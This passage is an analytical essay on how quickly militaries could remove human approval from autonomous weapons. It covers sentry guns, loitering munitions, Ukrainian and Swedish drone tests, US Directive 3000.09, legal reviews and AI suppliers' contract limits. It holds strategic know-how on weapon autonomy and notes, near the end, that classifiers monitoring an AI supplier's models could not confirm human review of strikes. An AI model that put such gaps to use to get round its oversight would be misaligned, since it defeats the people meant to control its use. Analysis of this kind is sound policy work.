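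The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, which would need new software, displays and training. Hawley agrees that people matter but doubts they can supervise such a system reliably. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its settings. Crews can also fail when automation isn't the obvious cause. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets over the Red Sea within about a minute, destroying one. Investigators blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment, and found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation.

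### Weapons aimed at people and vehicles

The South Korean company DODAAM originally designed its Super aEgis II, a turret with a heavy machine gun, to detect a person, speak a warning and fire on its own, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. Prospective buyers reportedly worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM revised it to offer three modes. The strictest requires an operator to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire, while the loosest lets the gun operate without supervision.

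DODAAM says that all its customers use the strictest mode. They reportedly include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which use the gun to guard air bases and other important sites. The only evidence for the redesign and the customers' settings is the company's own account in a 2015 BBC report, which is now more than a decade old.

As in Jette's plan for the Army's turret, the designers added human approval to a weapon that already worked without it. The buyers had good reason to ask for this, because the gun finds people by their heat and movement and cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, although DODAAM was reportedly working on software to recognise uniforms. A password and a configuration setting prevent the gun from firing without approval, as described in premise 2, but they are there because the gun is not good enough at identifying targets to do without them. A customer that cared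 less about mistakes could probably change the mode, since it chose the mode in the first place, but it is unclear whether it could do so without DODAAM's help.

The two other sentry guns in the SIPRI survey, Samsung's SGR-A1 and the Israeli Sentry Tech, reportedly lacked this choice and could only alert an operator, who then took over. South Korea developed its sentry guns for the border with North Korea, but it never deployed them in the demilitarised zone because the 1953 armistice bars weapons there, whether or not a human approves each shot.

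Britain's Brimstone missile also moved towards more human control. In radar mode, the crew program an area before launch, and the missile searches it for armoured vehicles and attacks what it finds. It reportedly uses detailed radar images to reject cars, buses and buildings. Missiles fired together can coordinate to avoid all hitting the same vehicle. Nobody approves the individual target, so bystanders depend mainly on the crew's judgement before launch about who is in the area. The dual-mode version, from 2008, added laser guidance, which lets an operator mark the exact vehicle to hit.

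A force that wanted less control could therefore go back to the older mode. Of the weapons here that attack vehicles, Brimstone fits premises 1 and 2 best, because its makers designed it to select targets on its own and kept that ability when they added the newer mode. But it is a missile with a short flight and a limited search area, which makes it very different from a drone that roams for hours.

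Norway's Naval Strike Missile works in a similar way, searching an assigned area for ships that match a stored library of shapes. Users can reprogram its attack criteria to suit different rules of engagement. Its maker, Kongsberg, says the chance of hitting a civilian ship is close to zero. Boulanin and Verbruggen could not establish how much control an operator has after launch.

Loitering munitions search for longer. The Israeli Harpy, which hunts radars, has only an autonomous mode. Three later Israeli models, the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K, can also work with an operator. They can stay in the air for three to nine hours. Users seem to keep the autonomous mode for attacks on air-defence radars and prefer the operator-guided mode for targets such as armoured vehicles.

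The difference is partly technical. A military radar transmits a signal that a munition with a suitable seeker can recognise fairly easily. To find a vehicle, the munition uses optical and infrared sensors, and an operator watches what they show. The Harop therefore has a latent autonomous capability against radars but perhaps none against vehicles, so switching it to autonomous mode may do little for a force that wants to hit tanks.

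Boulanin and Verbruggen call the guided mode "human-in-the-loop", but they describe an operator who supervises the attack and can abort it until a few seconds before impact. If the munition starts its dive without waiting for the operator's consent, the mode is "human-on-the-loop". Azerbaijan's forces reportedly chose the guided mode when they used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 and hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers. In that mode, the operators could have done anything from picking each target to watching the screen.

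Other states had the chance to field such weapons but declined. The American LOCAAS, a small loitering munition meant to find missile launchers, could fly out about 70 miles and search 62 square miles for anything that matched its target library. CNAS says that it passed its tests but that Pentagon leaders feared it would hit the wrong things, especially over larger areas and longer flights. A data link would have let an operator check targets, but it would have added cost and given an enemy new weaknesses to exploit. The Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS. Germany and Britain cancelled similar projects, and Boulanin and Verbruggen cite cost and technical problems as reasons, along with the controversy over autonomy. To reverse their decisions, these states would have to manufacture the weapons rather than just change a mode.

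The United States had been less cautious at sea. In the early 1980s the Navy fielded an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for a ship if it did not find one at the expected location. The Navy never used the missile in combat and has since retired it.

### The Bullfrog turret

In July 2026 the American company Allen Control Systems announced a contract to supply its Bullfrog turret for the US Marine Corps' L-MADIS, a light vehicle that defends against drones. The turret combines a gun with cameras and software that finds, follows and aims at targets. Roaten reported in *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon* that the company had not disclosed the contract's value and that it was unclear which of the four versions the Marines were getting. TechSpot puts the initial prototype contract at $6.2 million and says it is for the version with a 7.62mm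 machine gun. The company says the US Army and Navy already use Bullfrog.

Accounts differ on the operator's role. According to TechSpot, the turret presents its targets to an operator for approval, and the maker says a person must give the command to fire, which would put a human in the loop. But Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, calls the turret "fully autonomous" and says a human "remains on the loop".

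Both accounts could be right if Bullfrog has two modes or if different customers get different versions. One of the writers may also be using the terms loosely, as people in this field often do. Premise 2 holds for Bullfrog only if the turret can already fire without approval. If it can't, adding that ability would probably take little software, since the system already does everything up to the shot. Both descriptions come from trade reporting on a product its maker is trying to sell, not from Marine Corps rules or test results.

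It is also unclear whether Bullfrog is a defensive or an offensive weapon. Its maker sells it as a defence against small and medium-sized drones, a role much like that of Phalanx. But TechSpot noticed that company footage shows the turret switching from targets in the air to targets on the ground, with no visible software protection against selecting people. A promotional video is unlikely to show such a protection, so its absence proves little, but the footage does suggest that the turret can aim at things other than drones. If so, the restriction to drones may be another setting, separate from the operator's approval. Changing both settings would then make Bullfrog closer to the Super aEgis II.

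### How many weapons are there?

Boulanin and Verbruggen found 154 military systems that use autonomy for some part of targeting. Twenty-three of them are unarmed, and the status of one more is unknown. Of the remaining 130, 50 only advise an operator, 49 can engage targets without an operator's direct involvement, and 31 are unclear. According to a footnote to the figure of 49, open sources did not show whether the recognition software was connected to automatic fire control. The footnote would make more sense attached to the 31 unclear systems, but if it is in the right place, it is doubtful whether even the 49 can engage targets on their own.

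The survey counts models, so it does not show how many individual weapons exist. Its lists of weapons with autonomous engagement also include some that were never fielded, including five cancelled loitering munitions. But a single model can be widespread. The phrase "many weapons" is clearly accurate for defences against missiles and aircraft, since at least 89 countries had automatic air-defence systems in 2017 and 63 of them had more than one type.

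The documented list is much shorter for weapons used against people and vehicles. In 2017 it included one sentry gun, the Super aEgis II, which had three users, and three loitering munitions with both modes, of which only the Harop had more than one user. It also included Brimstone, which the survey left out of its count along with other guided missiles. Bullfrog may now belong on the list too. This evidence supports "several models" better than "many weapons", and the only source for how customers use the Super aEgis II is its maker.

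The survey is also nine years old, so it predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the hundreds of drone types that followed, and the reported Ukrainian test of drones that could attack without approval. The true number today could be far higher, but a long list of drone types does not show how many can select and attack a target alone. If premise 1 is true of weapons aimed at people and vehicles, it is probably because of weapons that lack an autonomous mode today but could easily gain one.

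## Whether the weapon would work without its operator

The best objection to the argument about speed is that a weapon needs more than a disabled approval gate to be useful without its operator. Besides approving strikes, an operator watching the video may notice that a tank is an inflatable decoy, or that the men beside it are on the operator's own side. A force that removes the operator therefore needs software that recognises targets reliably, an onboard computer to run it, tests that show how often it fails, protection for friendly troops, training, and commanders who trust the weapon.

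Preparation time runs from the decision to drop a restraint to the first militarily effective use. It includes only the part of this work that is still unfinished when the decision comes. The objection succeeds only if much of the work has to wait until then.

### Preparing while people still approve attacks

Jamming gives a force a good reason to install the computer anyway. Many Ukrainian drones already carry a small module that guides them to the target after lock-on. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100. Trench Art reports that such guidance spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and reached longer-range ones in 2026. According to Resilience Media, another maker is shipping tens of thousands of flight computers, and a drone with one can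 reportedly join a coordinated swarm after a software upgrade.

A chip that can track a truck that an operator has selected may be too weak to find the truck by itself. The Fourth Law said its recognition software ran on very cheap hardware, but it was still testing the software when it spoke to CSIS.

Recognition software also helps a force that keeps its operators, because it shows a tired pilot where to look. ZIR, another Ukrainian kit, can recognize infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, and lock on to them from 1 km away. But these categories don't identify whose side a target is on, and a minivan may belong to either army or to a farmer. Decoys, fog and darkness make recognition harder.

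Human approval also produces data for testing whether the weapon would work without it. Each time an operator accepts or rejects a proposed target, the force learns whether a person agreed with the software. The force can also have the software choose a target on every flight without acting on the choice, then compare that choice with the pilot's.

The number of tests needed is manageable. If the software is wrong with probability *p*, the chance of no mistakes in *n* independent proposals is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5 percent when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so 3,000 proposals without a mistake would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the software errs less than about once in 1,000 proposals. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, which could supply more than 3,000 proposals if each flew once.

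Such records would probably overstate how well the software would work alone, though. The pilot has already flown to a likely spot away from friendly positions, which makes the software's choice easier. The records also leave out every target the software failed to propose. If operators approve almost everything out of habit, their approval is weak evidence that the software chose well. The enemy also adapts. CSIS says recognition models need continual retraining on new combat footage, so a good record from March may not predict performance in June.

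Armies can also run tests in peacetime. In 2026 Australian, American and British soldiers programmed swarms of drones that picked out targets in English woodland, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). Training would add little delay, since CSIS found that soldiers learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Flying skill matters even less without a pilot, although somebody still has to learn where and when to send the drones.

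Protecting friendly troops is harder. Aircraft can answer a radio query that identifies them, but infantry generally cannot, so an army has to use a map to keep its drones away from its soldiers, and units have to report their positions promptly. Ukraine has a shared digital map. Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) reports that Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, expects AI systems to merge into one network overseeing the battlefield. He expects the resulting "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years. For now, according to the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Ukrainian jamming often disrupts Ukrainian drones. An army with that problem would also struggle to keep self-targeting drones away from its own patrols.

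Commanders' trust is the least predictable requirement. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study and formerly advised the Ukrainian government, told Nover for *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that one chip for recognition and another for navigation would already let a drone find and attack a target. Ukrainian forces did not allow this because the software made too many mistakes. In one case it classed a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but those who saw the mistake decided they could not leave such decisions to a machine.

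A force can build trust in a weapon while its operators remain in place, but it cannot set in advance how long that will take, and one mistake may undo the trust earned by months of good results.

### Hit rates with and without machine guidance

The best-known figures come from the same CSIS study, released in March 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). Machine guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Units that had needed eight or nine drones per target often needed only one or two.

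CSIS drew these numbers from interviews rather than a controlled trial, though several Ukrainian organisations agreed on them. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, so for them the improvement is closer to a doubling. A strike counts as a success if it lands within a "reasonable radius" of the aim point, so a successful strike may disable a tank without destroying it.

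More importantly, an operator chose the target whether or not the drone had guidance. The drone took over only after lock-on, so the figures are not evidence that a drone can choose targets well. They even weaken the case for removing the operator, because guidance alone already gets a drone through jamming on its final approach. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes such a strike. A commander ordered an attack on a vehicle about 20 km from the launch site, and the drone kept its lock on the vehicle despite a poor link.

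### The ten-drone test

Evidence about drones that choose their own targets is much thinner. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the developer behind the unconfirmed Ukrainian test, described it to New Scientist. *Без оператора і без зв’язку* ("Without an operator and without a link"; Шподарева, 2026) retells his account in detail. By his account, about two years earlier a Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters three to five kilometres to a chosen area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, where they began searching for targets and attacking them. They had no connection to an operator and sent back no video.

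Kokhanovskyy, who was not present, is quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) as saying that piloted drones later inspected the area and found that the ten AI-controlled drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck." He says the attack was a test and that "we" never adopted the method more widely.

This is a second-hand account from a man who makes drones, and the observers he cites saw only the aftermath. Nobody has said how many drones found a target, how many struck the same one, or whether any hit something that should not have been attacked. If a separate drone hit each casualty and the truck, about three in ten succeeded. That is far below the rate for guided drones, but ten drones are too few for a firm comparison, and there may have been few targets in the area.

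The test also avoided the hardest part of the job, which is telling one side from the other. Kokhanovskyy said that everything the drones found in the zone would be dead. If the unit chose a zone that held only Russians, the drones only had to find soldiers and vehicles.

Ukraine's stated policy rules out such attacks. Tsvok says the country is not building fully autonomous weapons and that a human keeps the final decision, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army*. He told AP the goal was battlefield efficiency, not "100% autonomy". Tom's Hardware reports a ban on fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, and says officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a broader ban on any use of AI in the final stage. That wording can't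 be right, because Tsvok openly describes AI steering drones onto targets in their last seconds.

Bondar said in a 2025 interview that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI, only a white paper without legal force. The ban may have come later, or it may be a military instruction she did not count as regulation.

The ban may be part of the reason the test was not repeated. Kokhanovskyy thinks Ukraine should change its rules, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which suggests that the rules make some difference. He is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step. But Bondar says Ukraine does not put ethical questions first and keeps a human in the loop mainly as a safety measure.

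Poor performance explains more. Every branch of the forces that Bondar consulted distrusted the technology. One academic concluded that the test must have shown humans to be more effective, but this is a guess because the unit has published no results. Lack of need probably mattered too, because lock-on guidance was solving much of the jamming problem with less risk to Ukrainian troops.

If so, the restraint is weaker than the policy implies. Better recognition software, or jamming that cuts the link before lock-on, would remove the practical reasons for the restraint. Bondar's evidence dates from early 2025, and software that was too unreliable then may be reliable enough now.

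### A test flight in Sweden

In September 2026 several outlets reported that a Swedish drone had picked its own target and bombed it. The flight took place in January, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026) ("Without human intervention"). The drone was an ALMA from the arms company BAE Systems, with software from the Swedish firm Scaleout. It found several objects on a snowy test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive.

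Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that people had set the limits of the drone's mission, including a map that a person drew, and that someone pressed a button to start the mission. A pilot stood by throughout but did not intervene, so the drone had a human on the loop.

Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, reports that the drone carried this small commercial computer and had "zero external comms". InternetUA says the connection stayed up throughout the exercise. Both reports may be true if the drone had a link but did not use it to choose or attack the target.

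The flight partly answers the objection, because Sweden is not at war. Engineers there rehearsed the whole sequence from detection to attack with a pilot ready to take over. They may not need much combat footage either. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports that Scaleout is working with another company, AI Verse, to train models on artificial data and improve them on the devices that use them.

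The flight shows that a small drone can carry out the sequence, but not that a commander could rely on it near friendly troops. A large vehicle in a snowy clearing is an easy target, and the rate of false alarms can't be estimated from one success.

### How quickly the software changes

The clearest Ukrainian figure for update speed comes from Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles by sound. Zvook needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new threat, and its engineers then update all the stations remotely. Recognising a camouflaged vehicle from a moving drone is harder, so a useful visual update probably takes at least about a week. CSIS says that Ukrainian firms prefer small models trained on small datasets partly because they can retrain them quickly.

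Moving software to a new type of drone takes longer. Fitting the ZIR kit takes several weeks to a month because each new drone needs manual adjustments. The American company Shield AI got its autonomy software to control a new interceptor in under two months, according to UAS Vision's *Shield AI and Destinus Demonstrate Autonomous Strike and Teaming Capabilities*. That was only the first phase, and it came before any demonstration of a coordinated strike.

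The United States wants to speed up its own updates. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026. The guidance encourages the armed forces to use AI to write software, but requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. An approval gate should certainly count as such a function. AI-written code must also go through the same kinds of review and security testing as other code, and developers must record the models and important datasets they used.

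The guidance gives no update times, so it does not show that the Pentagon can now update as fast as Ukraine. AI may cut the time to write a new version from weeks to days, but human review and field trials would then take up most of the schedule. A force could skip the review and trials to save time in an emergency, but it would then not know how the weapon behaves.

### Whether desperation lowers the standard

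Ukraine is a good test of whether a state losing a war would use autonomous weapons without waiting for reliable software, as a believer in the speed argument could claim. It is short of soldiers and fighting for its survival. CSIS reports that its military's main aim for new technology, though not yet part of a formal strategy, is to replace people in direct combat with machines. Ukraine had the parts for an autonomous attack drone and reportedly tried one, yet about a year later its forces still insisted on a human decision.

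Part of the explanation is that desperation makes only some mistakes more acceptable. A desperate government may care less about killing civilians, but it still has good reason to avoid killing its own soldiers or wasting drones on decoys.

Enemy jamming could make it worthwhile to switch to autonomous drones even if their software doesn't improve. Suppose a guided drone hits 75 percent of the time once its operator has locked on. If 90 percent of drones keep their link until lock-on, about 68 percent of all drones launched succeed, and an autonomous drone would have to do better than that. If heavier jamming lets only 20 percent get that far, the overall rate falls to 15 percent. An autonomous drone that hits a valid target one time in four would then be the better weapon, provided that the other three attempts do no serious harm.

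Russia may be less patient. According to a CSIS study summarised in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), it tests available AI tools in combat and expands what works. That approach tolerates early failures. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) attributes three civilian deaths in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to a Russian drone with experimental AI. So the reply has some force, but mainly where the mistakes harm someone other than the military that makes them.

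### From open water to a city street

Where a weapon is used can greatly reduce what its software has to recognize. In a stretch of sea closed to civilian traffic, a drone only needs to tell a ship from the waves and perhaps one class of ship from another. In a strip of front line that civilians and friendly troops have left, nearly every moving vehicle is hostile. The commander has identified the enemy in advance by choosing the area, as the Ukrainian unit seems to have done.

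This works only while the area stays as the commander imagined it. A patrol may lose its way, a wounded soldier may crawl back towards his own lines, or a family may return to a farmhouse. Surrendering soldiers are a problem even in a perfectly cleared zone, because the drone has to detect a change in what they are doing, which their location does not reveal.

Operating without human control is easier in the sky in most respects. The Swedish company Nordic Air Defense says its K100XR, a 30 cm interceptor that flies at over 350 km/h, finds and attacks drones without outside control (InternetUA, *У Швеції створили дрон-перехоплювач, який здатен самостійно виявляти та знищувати цілі* ["Sweden has built an interceptor drone"], 2026). A mistake in the air is less likely to kill anyone, but over a front crowded with both sides' drones, the interceptor could easily destroy a friendly one.

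Choosing an area in a city identifies almost none of the people in it, so Ramos's objection that machines lack judgement is strongest there. CSIS reports that dense towns in eastern Ukraine often confuse even advanced sensors and well-trained operators. ZIR can recognise a civilian car, but that helps little when the decision depends on who is inside.

### How long preparation would take

The estimates below assume a force at war that already has the weapons in service, and they leave out any time needed for legal approval. They cover the first effective use of tens or hundreds of weapons, but equipping a whole army would take longer.

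| Weapon and setting | Work left after the decision | Preparation time (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence with an automatic mode, against missiles | Orders and a changed setting | Minutes to hours |
| Munition with an autonomous mode, against radars | Mission planning | Hours to a day |
| Interceptor drone that can already find its target, near the front | Software change, separation from friendly drones | Days to weeks |
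| Strike drone with tested recognition software, in a cleared strip of front | Software change, agreed zones, a short trial | Days to three weeks |
| Camera-guided drone without ship recognition, in closed waters | Training and testing the software | Weeks to three months |
| Strike drone with lock-on guidance only, in a cleared strip of front | Recognition software, possibly a better chip, trials | One to six months |
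| Drone that a pilot steers by hand, in a cleared strip of front | All of that, plus new modules | Three to twelve months |
| Any strike drone in an inhabited city, sparing civilians | Judgement that no fielded software has shown | Years, if at all |

The estimates of days and weeks are based on Zvook's one-week update and the time needed to agree safe zones with neighbouring units. The estimates of months are based on the ZIR and Shield AI integration times, plus time for trials. A peacetime American force that followed all its testing rules could take longer than most of these estimates.

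Whether a force would need three weeks or six months to remove its operators depends largely on whether it has tested recognition software on their flights. This testing is useful even if the operators stay, so a force can do most of it without deciding to remove them.

The last row depends on what the force counts as success. A force that does not care about civilians and has no troops in the city could attack there almost as soon as it could at the front.

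## Who may change the setting, and which rules bind them

The preparation times above do not include legal and official approval. If approval took months, it could cause a delay that the technology does not. The United States has published the most detailed rules.

### Two rounds of approval

Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 text, the process works like this:

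1. The department decides whether the weapon is exempt and, if so, records the decision.
2. If it is not exempt, three people review it before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that a testing plan exists and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.
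3. The developer builds and tests the weapon.
4. Before troops use it in operations, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research under secretary's place and the three review it again. This time they look at test results, training and doctrine, and the lawyers must have finished.

The second review also applies to prototypes, unless troops use them only in tests, exercises or experiments.

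The directive sets no deadline for either review, and outsiders can't easily find out how long one takes. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson said "we cannot comment" on the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). One person told Breaking Defense that before the 2023 revision there was no clear answer to "who do I talk to" to start a review, and that the new text put the mechanics in place. Clearer steps should help reviews start sooner, but they may not shorten the reviews themselves.

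Before fielding, reviewers must confirm that the developer can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible safety rule, but the same capability also lets a force quickly issue a version without the approval gate.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use. The second is weapons with a human on the loop that defend bases, crewed ships or crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one by one, provided that they target objects and not people. A third, similar exemption covers weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles. The fourth covers non-lethal weapons that disable equipment without physical force, such as jammers. Phalanx fits the second exemption easily, and Bullfrog probably fits it as long as it shoots only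 at drones. If Bullfrog's crew let it select soldiers on the ground as targets, it would need the full review.

### Changes to a weapon already in service

If a modification makes a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous, it needs the same senior review as a new autonomous weapon. A weapon that has already passed review needs another if its algorithms, missions, environment or targets "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially". Removing the requirement for human approval should clearly count as a substantial difference. Lowering the confidence threshold at which the software asks for approval from 95 percent to 70 percent is harder to classify, and the engineers making the change may see it as routine tuning.

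New software must also go through testing. The directive describes a weapon by its operating states and by a "state transition matrix", which shows how the weapon can move between them. In a weapon with an approval gate, the only route from "target proposed" to "firing" passes through "waiting for consent". Removing the gate adds a direct route, which may require new operational tests of the whole system. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides how much testing is necessary.

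Selecting a mode that is already installed changes neither the code nor the matrix, so it is not a modification in the ordinary sense, but using the weapon in that mode still employs it. A separate paragraph makes combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations, responsible for ensuring that weapons "are not employed or modified" outside the exemptions without specific approval. This closes most of the gap that might otherwise lead a commander to conclude that no approval is necessary.

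Whether a commander needs further approval to use a weapon's autonomous mode therefore depends on how the weapon was fielded. If officials approved it with both modes, a commander can select the autonomous one at any time for the approved missions and targets. A crew can do the same with an exempt defensive weapon. But if the force fielded the weapon as semi-autonomous, with a latent autonomous ability, the commander needs specific approval first. The directive is vague about which reviews this approval requires, since the first review comes "before formal development" and this weapon is already in service. Perhaps only the fielding review would apply.

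A force can therefore complete the slow reviews years before a war. If an army's drones have passed both reviews with the autonomous mode included, it would need no further senior review to use that mode.

If a commander does need approval, any one of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The request and signature could take a few hours. The directive does not limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to tell Congress. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the requirements for testing and legal review still apply.

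### The 2026 revision

The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. The deputy secretary, who grants waivers, signed the 2023 version and could presumably sign its replacement. Under the memorandum of June 2026, the new version was due on 3 September. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported in June that the department had said little about how it applied the existing directive. Senator Gallego's office published questions to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, including how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and asked for answers by 26 June.

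There appears to be no public report that the revision has come out, so it may be late or just unpublished. The 2023 text is the best available guide, but it may no longer be in force.

The rule has become easier to change. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the department had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. The memorandum's yearly review gives officials a more frequent chance to loosen or tighten this directive.

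Other approvals are getting faster. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to reform the lengthy process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin work by October 2027. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), its planners wrote that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." That remark concerns the command's powers, not the approval of weapons. But the command's head, as a combatant commander, would be one of the people responsible for keeping unapproved modes switched off, while running an organisation meant to get more autonomous weapons into use.

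### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia, Ukraine and China are parties to the protocol, but the United States and Israel are not. The American directive does, however, require legal reviews of weapons and modifications to them.

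Lawyers disagree about when altered software makes a weapon new. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews of new weapons includes existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function. On a narrow reading, a drone that already recognised tanks needs no new review when it gets a better recognition model, because its function has not changed. On a broad reading, any change that could affect which objects the drone attacks needs a review, because the lawyers' original judgement depended on how well the drone told lawful targets from unlawful ones.

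The broad reading is more faithful to the purpose of the review but hard to follow in a war. If engineers retrain a model every week, lawyers have to review 52 versions of a single drone's software a year, and they would probably end up approving them with little scrutiny. A compromise is to approve a range of performance in advance and review only versions that fall outside it. The American test of a substantial difference works roughly this way.

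Removing human approval should trigger a review even on the narrow reading, since the software takes over a decision that a person used to make. If the mode is already installed, whether it needs a new review depends on what the lawyers examined the first time. If they assumed an operator would approve every target, they have not reviewed the weapon's use without approval. Attacking without approval is also arguably a new "method of warfare", even if the weapon is the same.

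The legal review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does not guarantee much delay before the setting is changed. Article 36 sets no minimum time for a review, does not require a state to publish the result, and gives no outside body the power to check it. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, so a lawyer has to decide whether the particular weapon could be used lawfully in the expected conditions. The lawyer might well need no more than a day to approve a drone for hunting tanks on a strip of the front cleared of civilians.

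Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is the hardest of these rules to escape formally. A state that withdraws from the protocol stays bound for a year or, if it is at war when the year ends, until the war is over.

### Congress

A law would be harder to lift than a directive because the Pentagon could not repeal it alone. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text closely follows a bill from Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

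The draft would require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise them, step in and end an attack. The weapons would need a fail-safe for manual control and records of how they chose their targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The draft reserves only one decision entirely for people, the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon. For everything else, a human on the loop seems to be enough. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

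The committee's provisions could become law only if the full Senate and the House of Representatives agreed on one text and the president signed it, and it is unclear whether they survived. If they did, their effect on how fast human control could be abandoned depends on whether the law keeps the urgent-need waiver. The Arms Control Association does not say whether it does. With the waiver, the deputy secretary could still waive the review in an afternoon.

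Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a five-second rule that would apply to individual attacks instead of the approval of weapons. ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time helps little after about seven. It deliberately set the minimum low, at five. Part of its evidence is a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars understand the traffic around them. A driver looking at a familiar road has an easier job than an operator looking at a blurred truck, so five seconds may be too short even by ARI's own reasoning.

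ARI also cites the Patriot shootdowns and puts the crew's time in the Tornado case at under ten seconds, while the summary of the British inquiry puts it at about one minute. If the inquiry is right, the case weakens the proposal, because the crew had about twelve times the proposed minimum time and still fired at a friendly aircraft.

The rule would at least make attacking without approval an exception that somebody has to justify. But it would exempt defences that must react at once, and commanders could waive it for other missions if they notified Congress. A commander in a hard war would probably waive it on the first day, so the rule would hardly delay attacks without approval.

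### Whether a supplier could refuse

Companies write most of this software, and they can refuse the Pentagon's terms, as the AI company Anthropic did in early 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's article, the Pentagon had adopted a policy that suppliers must allow "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Hegseth then ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. ARI cites a March news report that Anthropic had sued.

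Anthropic objected to the technology's reliability, not to autonomous weapons as such. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help make them more reliable. A refusal on these grounds should end once the models are reliable enough, so it would restrain the Pentagon least when autonomous weapons are most useful.

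Hours after Hegseth's order, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon whose terms included "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." OpenAI said it would enforce this by keeping its models in data centres instead of installing them on weapons. But a model in a data centre can pick targets and send the list to a drone. Transformer notes that battlefield drones often use a small vision model on board and get everything else from the cloud. OpenAI also planned to monitor use with classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests. A source who knew about the negotiations told The Verge that the classifiers could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a strike.

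Another of OpenAI's terms provided for human approval "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." The directive does not require a human in the loop, so this term adds little. Because the term depends on Department policy, the Pentagon could also loosen OpenAI's limit by relaxing the directive, without renegotiating the contract. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the company does not get to make operational decisions.

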